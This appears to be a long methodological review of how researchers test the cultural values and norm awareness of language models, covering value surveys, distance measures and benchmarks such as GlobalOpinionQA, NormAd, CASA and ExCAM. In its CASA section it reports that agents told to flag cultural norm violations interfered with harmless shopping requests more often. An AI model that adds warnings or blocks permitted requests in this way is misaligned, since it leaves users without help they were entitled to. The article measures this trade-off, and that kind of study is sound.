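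Survey questions usually need some editing before testers give them to a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer, and changed "your life" to "human life". The tester also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. It can be a single reply, the share of each option among many sampled replies, or the probability the model gives each option before the system picks a word.

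### What the surveys measure

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and runs in waves so that researchers can follow how values change. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the seventh wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. A team of social scientists writes a master questionnaire of about 290 questions in English, and national teams translate it, test it and give it to a random sample of adults, normally at least 1,200.

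The questions cover some topics more than others. *ACE-Align* (2026) sorts 240 of them by topic, and 61 deal with political interest, participation and regimes, while 12 deal with religious values. A tester who averages over all the questions therefore gives politics about five times the weight of religion, probably without meaning to.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys. Its staff choose the questions and hire local firms to do the interviews. Many questions are about politics and other countries. Because opinions on these subjects can change within months, Pew tries to interview in all countries at about the same time.

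Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module is much shorter. Its 24 questions produce six scores for each country: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (roughly, competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation, and indulgence as opposed to restraint. Many of the questions are about work, such as how important it is to have a boss you can respect. Each score uses the average answers to four questions:

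score = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Hofstede fixed the weights λ₁ and λ₂. As *CulturePark* (2024) explains, researchers can choose the constant C to bring scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to align new data with Hofstede's old results. A power distance score of 60 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another country's score calculated with the same constant.

Hofstede's first survey covered 116,000 people in 40 countries, but they all worked with IBM, and one company's staff don't represent a nation. Critics also object that he equates countries with cultures, that his scheme is too simple, and that it may be out of date. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) reports these criticisms but still uses Hofstede's survey module, alongside the World Values Survey. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language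 Models* (2023) defends value surveys, including Hofstede's, by arguing that values stay constant while practices change. This defence is weak because the World Values Survey exists partly to record how values change.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) points out that people express values in everyday speech and decisions as well as in surveys, but no collection of speech or decisions covers as many countries as surveys do, in a common format and with details about each person. This is a good reason to use surveys for broad comparisons, though it doesn't show that they suit language models.

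### Measures of distance

Suppose a question has two options. In country A, 70% of people choose the first, and in country B, 30% do. A model gives the first option a probability of 95%.

The simplest comparison uses averages. Code the first option as 1 and the second as 0, so that the averages are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.95. The mean squared difference is the squared gap between the model's average and the country's, averaged over all *n* questions:

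MSD = (1/*n*) Σ (model average − country average)²

For this one question it is 0.25² = 0.06 for A and 0.65² = 0.42 for B.

The other common measures compare whole distributions. Write *pᵢ* for the share of people who choose option *i* and *mᵢ* for the model's share. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The divergence measures how poorly the model's shares predict the country's. It is 0.47 for A and 2.17 for B. Swapping *p* and *m* gives different numbers, so a tester has to report the direction. The divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an option that somebody chose.

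The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each side with the midpoint between them, *a* = (*p* + *m*)/2:

JS distance = √(½ KL(*p*‖*a*) + ½ KL(*m*‖*a*))

For country A, the midpoint is 82.5% and 17.5%. The divergence from it is 0.067 for the country and 0.103 for the model. The average is 0.085, and the distance is its square root, 0.29. With base-2 logarithms, the distance lies between 0 and 1, so researchers often subtract it from 1 to get a similarity. The model's similarity is about 0.71 to A and 0.39 to B.

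A high similarity score doesn't always indicate agreement. A and B disagree about the question, yet their similarity to each other is 0.66, not far below the model's 0.71 with A. A model can also score high by hedging. One that chose between the two answers at random would score 0.83 with both countries, which is higher than the example model's score even with A, where the example model favours the majority's answer.

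#### Averages, spread and structure

The average answer determines the distribution of answers only when a question has two options. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, so the average is 5.5. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 has the same average, so the mean squared difference is zero, which is a perfect match. But the model never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave, so its Jensen-Shannon similarity is zero, which is the worst possible score.

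Differences between human populations help show what counts as a large gap. On answers scaled from 0 to 1, Libovický found a mean squared difference of 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. These values correspond to typical gaps of roughly 0.9 and 2.4 points on a ten-point scale.

A model can match a population's average answer to each question and still combine those answers in a way no population does. People who want religion to have a stronger role in society, for example, are also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured such links as correlations between questions, across people for the human populations and across repeated runs for the model. In its best setup, the Mistral model came within 0.022 of American averages, about the difference between two Western countries. But its pattern of correlations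 was 1.62 away from the American one, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. The model's answers were too consistent with one another.

#### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel represent a country's values as a point on a map. They calculate its position from answers to ten questions in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, on topics including happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, the importance of God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride.

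To place countries on the map, a researcher first standardises each answer by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale doesn't outweigh a two-point one. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers on which people differ most, and a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. After a rotation that makes the two sums easier to interpret, the researcher rescales them with fixed formulas:

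*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The *x* axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. The *y* axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average over its respondents. A model's position is calculated from its answers using the same standardisation and weights. Its distance from a country is the length of the straight line between the two points, √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²).

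The map is easy to read, but its two components explain only 39% of the variation in the answers, so two models can give quite different answers and still appear at the same point.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Arora and colleagues tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three models that predate chatbots and can only fill in a missing word. They turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and subtracted the log probability of "unimportant" from that of "important". They did this in 13 languages, each standing for one country.

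The models gave different answers in different languages, but the differences didn't match those in the surveys. Correlations with the World Values Survey ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, depending on the model and topic, and no correlation with either that survey or Hofstede's scores was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The scoring also adds noise, because "important" may be much more common than its opposite in one language and only slightly more common in another. The models' answers also differed from one another, even between the two trained on Wikipedia.

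With ChatGPT, researchers could ask the survey questions directly. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked it Hofstede's 24 questions for the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. They asked how "an average Chinese" or "an average German" would answer, in English and in the local language, then correlated ChatGPT's scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions with each country's actual scores. The correlation was highest for the United States, at 0.70. For China, it was −0.77 in English and 0.54 in Chinese.

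Cao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT aligns best with American culture and that English prompts flatten the differences between countries. The evidence is thin, though later papers often cite the result. The American correlation of 0.70 is based on only six numbers, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). When the researchers asked about "the American culture setting" instead of the average American, the correlation fell to 0.41, and the same change raised China's from −0.77 to 0.32. They also set Hofstede's constants to zero, and different constants would reorder a country's six scores and change the correlation. The scores are also crude because ChatGPT replied in whole numbers. All the reported individualism scores are multiples of 17.5, whereas a real country's average can fall anywhere.

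#### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) got firmer results from a larger set of questions in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested one of the company's models by comparing the probability it gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, averaged over the questions.

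The model was asked the survey questions in three ways. With the questions as written, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a named country would respond, it gave answers closest to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect, and the model's answers in Russian were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'.

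The successful method can push a model's answers past people's real views and toward a national stereotype, which the average score doesn't show. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable and 42% call it acceptable. When told to answer as a Russian, the model put 73.9% on unacceptable and 0.5% on acceptable, and explained that Russians hold conservative views.

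When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than people's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model is closest to Americans on this question but very unlike them, so the country ranked most similar to a model may still be a poor match.

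#### Distance from the United States

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to psychological measures with large cross-cultural datasets, including the World Values Survey. GPT's answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell steeply with cultural distance from those societies, with a reported correlation of −0.70. Joe Henrich, one of the researchers, described the same pattern in terms of cultural distance from the United States, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* (2023).

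This correlation is better evidence of a Western lean than a list of the closest countries, because it uses the whole range of countries. But a correlation of −0.70 leaves about half of the variation between countries unexplained.

#### Cultural prompting on the map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed OpenAI's models on the Inglehart-Welzel map alongside 107 countries and territories, and later added GPT-4o. They told each model to answer in English as "an average human being", with the temperature set to zero. For every model except GPT-3, they used ten wordings of this instruction and averaged the resulting positions.

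All five models were on the self-expression side. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5 was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia. Tao and colleagues do not name the United States among the three nearest countries for any model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that Americans sit nearer the survival side of the map than Australians or the Nordic countries do. These results therefore support describing the models' values as "Western" better than as "American", although Durmus and colleagues, who used different questions and a different measure, found the United States among the closest countries.

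Tao and colleagues then used cultural prompting and told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. The average distance fell:

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

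The averages combine very different results for individual countries. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distances for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra rose by similar amounts. The low initial distance for Finland doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the country, because its default answers happened to lie near the Finnish average. Only the second prompt, which named the country, tested whether it could predict what Finns say.

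### Answers near the middle

Finland's case is an example of a general problem, which Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tried to correct for. They put Hofstede's questions to ten models, five American and five Chinese. Each model played an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages, three times over. Averaged over the models, the scores for all 20 countries lay close together near the middle of the scale, while the real countries were much further apart. (Averaging ten models exaggerates this, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.)

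If a model gives roughly the same middling answers for everyone, it will look accurate for any country that is itself middling. India had the smallest raw error for that reason. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide by the error instead of reporting it alone:

deviation ratio = (country's average distance from the global mean) / (model's average error for that country)

Suppose one country lies 30 points from the global mean and the model misses it by 15, while another lies 10 points from the mean and the model misses it by 10. Dividing distance by error gives ratios of 2 and 1. The first country has the higher ratio despite the larger error, because the model could only get within 15 points of it by moving away from the global mean.

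The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13 and Japan at 1.03. China scored 0.87, South Korea 0.79 and Bangladesh 0.59. Both Chinese and American models matched the United States better than they matched China. GLM-4, a small Chinese model, had the best ratio overall.

The formula suggests a harsher reading than Sukiennik and colleagues give. A model that always returned the global mean would miss each country by exactly that country's distance from the mean, so its ratio would be 1. Fifteen of the 20 countries have ratios below 1, which means the models did worse on them than if they had always returned the global mean. However, the paper's text describes the numerator as the *model's* distance from the global mean, which doesn't match its equation. Under that definition, a model that always returned the mean would score 0, and 1 would not be a meaningful threshold. The United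 States' large lead is the most reliable part of the result.

### Studies from 2026

Newer models still lean Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) replicated the map with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and again found every model it could place on the self-expression side. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the map test on models with downloadable weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Naming the country in the prompt helps on average, as it did with GPT-4, but the models still match some countries' survey answers poorly, even when software searches for a better prompt.

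Asking in more languages doesn't seem to make a model reproduce the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The judgements varied with the language, but not in the way that survey answers vary between countries, and they matched answers from WEIRD countries best. This agrees with what Durmus and colleagues found in three languages.

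*ChronoCulture* (2026) compares models' answers with several waves of surveys to find which year they match best. When the prompt gives no date, the newest survey year is the most common match, but older years together fit best on more than half of the questions for every model. Adding a date to the prompt does not reliably lead models to reproduce how survey answers changed over time. For example, on the importance of religion, Llama 3.3 underestimates the change among Americans, overestimates it among South Koreans, predicts none for Australians, and gets the direction wrong for Indians.

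The survey answers are also getting old. Interviews for the seventh wave began in 2017, so a model that accurately described Korean opinion in 2026 could lose points where opinion has changed since the survey. Testers should give the survey year next to the score and, where a question has several waves, check whether the model fits an earlier one better.

### Whether a model that answers holds a value

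"The model's values" has meant different things in these studies, depending on the instruction.

| Study | What the model had to do | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues, questions as written | Answer the survey question | The position the model states by default |
| Tao and colleagues, no country named | Answer as an average human being | A guess about people in general |
| Cao and colleagues; Sukiennik and colleagues; Tao and colleagues with a country | Answer for, or as, an average person from a country | A prediction about that country |

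Only the first of these seems to reflect the model's own values. GPT-4o's position near Finland on the map may instead reflect an error about what the average person values. A prompt that names a country tests the model's knowledge of that country, as did the Egyptian and American role-play by AlKhamissi and colleagues.

Even a default answer can be hard to interpret. The model in Durmus and colleagues' study assigned a 67.3% probability to "depends on the situation" when asked about sex between unmarried adults. In a written reply, it added that, as an AI system, it has no personal beliefs on such matters. The scoring treats that probability as a moral opinion, and a rather unusual one. Some of the ten questions behind the map make even less sense for a model, such as how happy the respondent is or whether they have ever signed a petition.

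Arora and colleagues follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, for whom values are "core conceptions of the desirable" that guide what people do. By that definition, an answer is evidence of a value only if it goes with behaviour. Tao and colleagues point to research linking people's survey answers to how they act, and warn against assuming the same of models. Libovický similarly says that a model may argue for a value when asked about it and then write texts that rest on the opposite one. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that forced choices can differ from what a model says when it answers freely, which adds to the doubt.

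A more basic objection is that survey questions may not measure the same thing in a model as in people. To rule out this problem between two groups of people, psychologists test for measurement invariance before comparing them on a scale. *Faithful or evasive?* cites warnings that researchers who apply human scales to AI without such a check risk an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing they are measuring. Repeating the test doesn't remove this risk because, as Nguyen and Ahmad say, a model could give stable answers that have nothing to do with what the questions measure in people.

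Language models do contain systematic information about values. *The Culture Within* measures how similarly each of three models represents different countries internally, and compares this with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations with the survey were 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. This shows that the models represent people's values, but a model could do that without having values of its own.

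It seems reasonable to say that a model has a value, in a limited sense, if it favours the same thing in questionnaire answers, advice and letters, whatever country or role the prompt mentions. This definition describes behaviour and leaves open whether anything lies behind it. The survey comparisons described here use only questionnaires, so they don't test for consistency across these tasks, and the developer in Seoul would still have to read the model's drafts.

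## Testing norms, conversation and free writing

A model may know that Koreans address professors formally and still write a message that addresses a professor too casually. Some researchers therefore test how a model uses its knowledge in a given situation, by asking it to judge someone's behaviour, choose a reply, complete a task on a website or write freely. The results can depend on the question format. Bagheri Nezhad cites work by Kabir and co-authors in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple choice, because models could express partial knowledge or give a plausible answer that wasn't among the options.

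### Judging etiquette

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built from etiquette pages for 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on community interviews. One story asks whether it is acceptable for Michael to finish everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The answer key lists "no" for Egypt, where, according to the Atlas, a guest should leave a little food.

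GPT-4 turned the norms into 2,633 short stories without place names. In some, the character follows a local norm, and in others the character breaks one. A third kind is neutral, because it draws on a norm from a culturally distant country and has nothing to do with the local one. The model has to answer yes, no or neutral, and the prompt gives it one of three kinds of context:

| Context in the prompt | For Michael's story | Best models | People |
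|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | Leave a small amount of food | 71–88% | 95.6% |
| Country and a general value | Egypt; appreciation for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Country only | Egypt | 51–56% | not measured separately |

When the prompt contains the rule, the task requires only careful reading, with no cultural knowledge. GPT-4 still got 12.4% of these stories wrong, even though it had written them. The further drop in accuracy when the prompt gives only the country shows how many more errors come from not knowing the rule or not applying it. A tester who reports only the country score can't distinguish poor reading from poor knowledge.

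Models did worst on neutral stories. Even with the rule in the prompt, the best ones averaged 42%, against 98% for people. Rao and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident and too inclined to agree, but the "neutral" label may also explain part of the gap. In one Mexican story, Alex offers some lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The rule is about complimenting the food, so the expected answer is "neutral", though many sensible readers would answer that sharing lunch is fine. If the prompt names only Mexico, it omits the rule needed to judge the story neutral.

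The human scores come from only a few people. Two graduate students from India judged 480 stories when given the rule. When given the country and value, students from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories each about their own country. Their scores on the three labels average about 89%, slightly below the published total. These results don't measure how well Egyptians would judge stories about Egypt.

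The models did better on English-speaking countries than on African-Islamic ones, and the gap was wider for larger and better-trained models. Gift-giving was the hardest subject because its rules cover details such as the number and colour of gifts. All the models date from before 2025, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

### Choosing a reply

Etiquette also depends on who is talking to whom. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) combines six situations, such as giving criticism or accepting food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife. Each of the 48 combinations becomes a short conversation with an opening line and five possible replies that make the same point in different styles. For example, a friend who failed an exam can sound proud, neutral or humble when describing the better study routine that followed.

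In a test by Havaldar and colleagues, three people from each of eight countries picked the most suitable of five replies, numbered 1 to 5. To allow for differences of opinion, the test accepts a range of replies for each country, from μ − 0.674σ to μ + 0.674σ after rounding, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that country's three choices. In a normal distribution, that range would contain the middle half of the answers.

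The five models did best on the United States (64.2% on average) and the Netherlands (63.8%), and worst on India (49.2%). They averaged 52.1% on South Korea. With 48 conversations per country, each model's score for a country has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The best model on South Korea, Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the worst, GPT-4.1, by four conversations.

The accepted range makes these scores hard to compare between countries. If all three annotators choose reply 2, only that reply counts as correct, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. If they choose 1, 2 and 3, all three count, and a random guess is right 60% of the time. It is therefore easier to score well on a country whose annotators disagree. When opinions are split, the range can also exclude a reply that an annotator chose. Choices of 1, 1 and 5 produce a range of 1 to 4, which rejects 5 but accepts 2,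 3 and 4, which nobody chose. Accepting any reply that at least one annotator picked would avoid this, although with only three annotators it would still miss many reasonable views.

Havaldar and colleagues found that preferences differed by relationship as well as by country. In India, people preferred more gratitude at work than within the family. A test that records only the country would average the two. But the conversations are all in English, which can't reproduce Korean speech levels, and the models choose replies instead of writing them.

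### Following norms while doing a task

An agent is a model that acts for the user, for instance by searching a shop's website and placing an order. If it misses a norm, it may buy something unsuitable. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CASA, a benchmark of shopping and discussion-forum tasks for 17 countries. In one task, a user asks for a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Giving a clock there brings to mind a phrase associated with death, so a good agent would mention this before buying one.

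GPT-4o drafted the requests, and three native speakers per country confirmed the norms. CASA has 618 requests that break a norm and 607 that respect one. Qiu and colleagues sent the first kind to models both as plain questions and as tasks for an agent, then measured how often the response recognised the broken norm:

| Model | Shopping, plain | Shopping, agent | Forum, plain | Forum, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
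| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 53.4% | 1.2% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents focus on extracting keywords for the task and lose the cultural details. The prompt also left agents little room to object, because it gave two examples of ordinary tasks and told them to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, without explaining what that meant. When Qiu and colleagues used culturally sensitive examples and told agents to stop and give reasons if a request broke a norm, GPT-4 recognised 32.2% of the problems in shopping and 53.4% in forums. Both figures are higher than its scores on plain questions, so most of the original gap came from the set-up and not from missing knowledge. Some gap remains, because GPT-4 scored 47.7% and 68.8% on plain questions when the prompt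 told it to be culturally aware.

With the new instructions, GPT-4's rate of helpful, norm-respecting answers to harmless shopping requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%. An agent that warns more often also interferes with harmless requests more often, so a tester should always include requests that need no warning.

CASA also has 622 tasks in which the website itself is misleading. For example, the user asks for a present for the new parent, but the shop sells only about four items, all ticking clocks. GPT-4o chose a forbidden item in 46.0% of shopping tasks and relied on bad advice in 57.4% of forum tasks. Real shops offer more choice, so the shopping figure probably overstates the risk. The instructions that helped agents recognise bad requests didn't reliably help here. With them, GPT-4's error rate in shopping rose from 34.8% to 40.2%.

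These agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks of the same two types, of which GPT-4o completed only 9.6%. Agents in 2026 are far more capable, so anyone planning to have one email the student's refusal should run a new test that includes plain questions for comparison.

### Writing without a list of answers

Testers can find assumptions in the text a model writes freely. Researchers call it extrinsic evaluation when they judge the text a model produces for a user's task, and intrinsic evaluation when they examine the probabilities behind that text. Bhatt and Diaz proposed extrinsic evaluation of cultural competence in a 2024 paper, which Rao and colleagues cite when they call for tests that go beyond etiquette.

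#### Western entities in Arabic text

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of evaluation. They collected 20,368 cultural entities in Arabic, including names, dishes, drinks and garments, each associated with the Arab world or the West. They also adapted 628 sentences from posts on X, leaving a gap in each where an entity had been. In 250 of these sentences, the context is clearly Arab, for example because the writer mentions prayer or Arab cooking.

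Their Cultural Bias Score compares every Western entity *b* with every Arab entity *a* as a filling for the gap in sentence *t*:

score = (1/(*N* × *M*)) Σ Σ 1[P(*b* | *t*) > P(*a* | *t*)]

*N* and *M* are the numbers of Arab and Western entities, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model assigns a higher probability to the Western entity and 0 otherwise. For example, two Arab drinks and two Western ones make four pairs. If the Western drink is more probable in three of them, the score is 75%.

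A model that used the Arab contexts correctly would score near 0. The 16 models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on neutral sentences, and even models trained only on Arabic did badly. Ranking entities at random would give a score of 50%, so the results are better evidence that the models failed to use the context than of the preference for Western entities that Naous and colleagues describe. For GPT-style models, the researchers also had to cut each sentence off at the gap, which removed any later clues.

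Stories written by models are stronger evidence of stereotyping. Naous and colleagues asked models in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab or Western names and compared the adjectives used in them. "Poor" was more typical of the Arab characters and "wealthy" of the Western ones. Many stories about Arab characters began by saying that the character was born into a poor, modest family.

The training text probably contributes to these problems. Of six Arabic collections that Naous and colleagues examined, Wikipedia was the most Western, because many of its articles are about Western subjects. Local news and posts on X were the least Western. According to Bagheri Nezhad, later work by Naous and Xu traces part of the bias to how models split Arabic words into tokens.

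#### What models associate with a nationality

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, asked three models to complete prompts such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including music, clothing and exercise, and collected 100 completions for each combination.

One study looked for two signs that a model treats a culture as foreign. The first is the word "traditional" or the culture's name, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The second is an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". For clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's completions for African-Islamic and several Asian regions contained the first sign. Explanations in brackets were rarest for English-speaking, western European and East Asian countries.

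Li and colleagues conclude that the models write as if their readers were Western. The use of "traditional" makes this plausible, since Algerians also eat pizza. The bracketed explanation of harira, a soup, is weaker evidence. The prompt is in English and describes the neighbour by nationality, so it is reasonable to expect a reader who doesn't know the dish. A fairer test would be to repeat the prompts in Arabic and check whether the model still explained harira.

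Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, gave models a less obviously cultural task, writing the moral of a story, and compared the results with people's answers in 14 pairings of language and culture. Morals from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini were close in meaning to human ones, and human raters preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than the human ones did, and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. A tester has to compare many outputs to notice this sameness, because each moral looks fine on its own.

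#### The pull towards Japan

Another way to find a model's default culture is to ask it questions that don't name a place. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 such questions for *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, including one about what values shape family life. They translated the questions into 24 languages, making 31,680 in all, and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly.

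Most answers were about somewhere that uses the language of the question, with the share ranging from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Japan stood out only among the remaining answers, where it was the most frequent country for five models and tied with the United States for Gemini. The United States led for GPT-4o mini and Command R. Across the eight models, Japan had about 13,300 mentions in languages other than Japanese, and the United States had about 9,500 in languages other than English. In Korean, 59% of answers were about countries where Korean is an official language, and the United States came up more often than Japan.

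Models named more places when asked in languages with more web text. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of places named was 0.84. Answers to questions in Assamese and Sundanese mostly referred to India and Indonesia, while answers to questions in English referred to 157 countries and regions.

To find out when models start to favour certain places, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, in English only. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every place gets an equal share and 0 when one place gets everything. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after tuning. The tuned model named more places, 174 compared with 109, but gave a larger share of its mentions to a few of them, chiefly the United States and Japan. The paper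 describes this fall in entropy as universal, but one Gemma model's entropy rose from 0.70 to 0.71.

The change can be traced more precisely in the OLMo models, because their developers publish the intermediate versions. In one of them, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after training on example responses and was 0.64 after the preference alignment that followed. This suggests that the training on example responses caused the drop. However, the untuned models received a reworded prompt because they can only continue text, and tuning tends to make answers more uniform on any subject.

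Other tests find a different default:

| Test | Task | Most common default |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | Choose a place and describe it | The language's own countries, then usually Japan or the United States |
| *Location Not Found* (2026) | Answer questions whose answer depends on an unstated location | The United States, even outside English |
| *DiSCo* (2026) | Choose among options from 12 cultures | Britain (18.2%) and the United States (17.0%) |

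An instruction to choose a place encourages a model to give an interesting example, which may favour Japan, whereas a question that leaves out the location encourages the most common answer. A claim that models "default to" one country therefore has to specify the task. The studies agree more on the effect of tuning. *Location Not Found*, which covers 32 models, also reports a stronger American bias after instruction tuning.

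For the Seoul app, the language of the request matters more than any of these defaults. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that changing the language of an open question changes both the quality of the answer and its cultural context. A developer who tests the app in English may therefore see different behaviour from what Korean students will see.

### Scoring free text

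Unlike a factual quiz, free text has no answer key, so someone has to decide what counts as good. The simplest method is to count named entities, such as the countries mentioned in answers about family life. This takes little effort and is fairly objective, but it misses tone, such as the politeness of a refusal that names no dish, place or festival.

Comparing word choice also requires no answer key. Naous and colleagues used the odds ratio, which divides a word's odds of appearing in one set of texts by its odds in the other. If "poor" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in stories about Western characters and 90 of 1,000 in stories about Arab ones, the odds are 30/970 and 90/910, and their ratio is 0.31. A value far below 1 means the word is typical of the Arab stories. The method can reveal a pattern across hundreds of drafts but can't be used to grade a single message.

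Human ratings and LLM judges can assess a whole text. How far they can be trusted seems to depend on what they have to decide:

| Decision | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this item Arab, Western or neither? (Naous and colleagues) | Two annotators | κ = 0.93 |
| Do the story, rule and label fit together? (Rao and colleagues) | Three annotators for each of 300 stories | κ = 0.56 |
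| Which places does the answer refer to? (Fernandez de Landa and colleagues) | LLM judge and a manual check of 264 items | 98% accuracy |
| Did the response recognise the broken norm? (Qiu and colleagues) | LLM judge and people, 10 responses | *r* = 0.999 |
| Did the agent use misleading content? (Qiu and colleagues) | LLM judge and people, 10 responses | *r* = 0.76 |
| Was the response helpful and within the norms? (Qiu and colleagues) | LLM judge and people, 10 responses | *r* = 0.51 |

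κ and *r* both equal 1 for perfect agreement but measure different things, so small gaps between rows mean nothing. As one would expect, agreement is high when the answer is visible in the text and lower when it takes judgement. The last figure is very uncertain, because a correlation of 0.51 from 10 responses is compatible with anything from slightly negative to 0.86. The sample is too small to support Qiu and colleagues' description of the agreement as moderate.

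#### Marking the errors

A single grade doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, borrowed a method from the evaluation of translations and trained models to mark each cultural error in a text. For every error, the model copies out the words at fault, names the type of error, rates it as minor (−1) or major (−5), and explains it. The points add up to the score, so a text without errors gets 0. (ExCAM then replaces the 0 with a number up to 1 for the model's confidence, to break ties.)

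The training data come from nine existing benchmarks, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. Verified answers serve as texts without errors. For texts with errors, Leiter and colleagues used the wrong options from quizzes or had a language model insert mistakes. Four people checked 100 of the inserted errors. Of the 80 samples that three of them rated, all three found a real cultural error in 93.8% but agreed that the marking was exact in only 61.2%.

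The better version of ExCAM was right 79.8% of the time on a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty texts. It did significantly better than GPT-5 on six of the nine sources, although it had trained on material from all nine. When the researchers left one source out of training, it still clearly beat the untrained models on four, but did no better than chance on irony.

An accuracy of 80% is less useful when errors are rare. ExCAM passed 87% of the correct texts and caught 72% of the faulty ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 messages contained an error, it would flag 72 of them and 117 of the other 900, so about six in ten flags would be false alarms. A person would have to check the flags, and 28 faulty messages would still get through.

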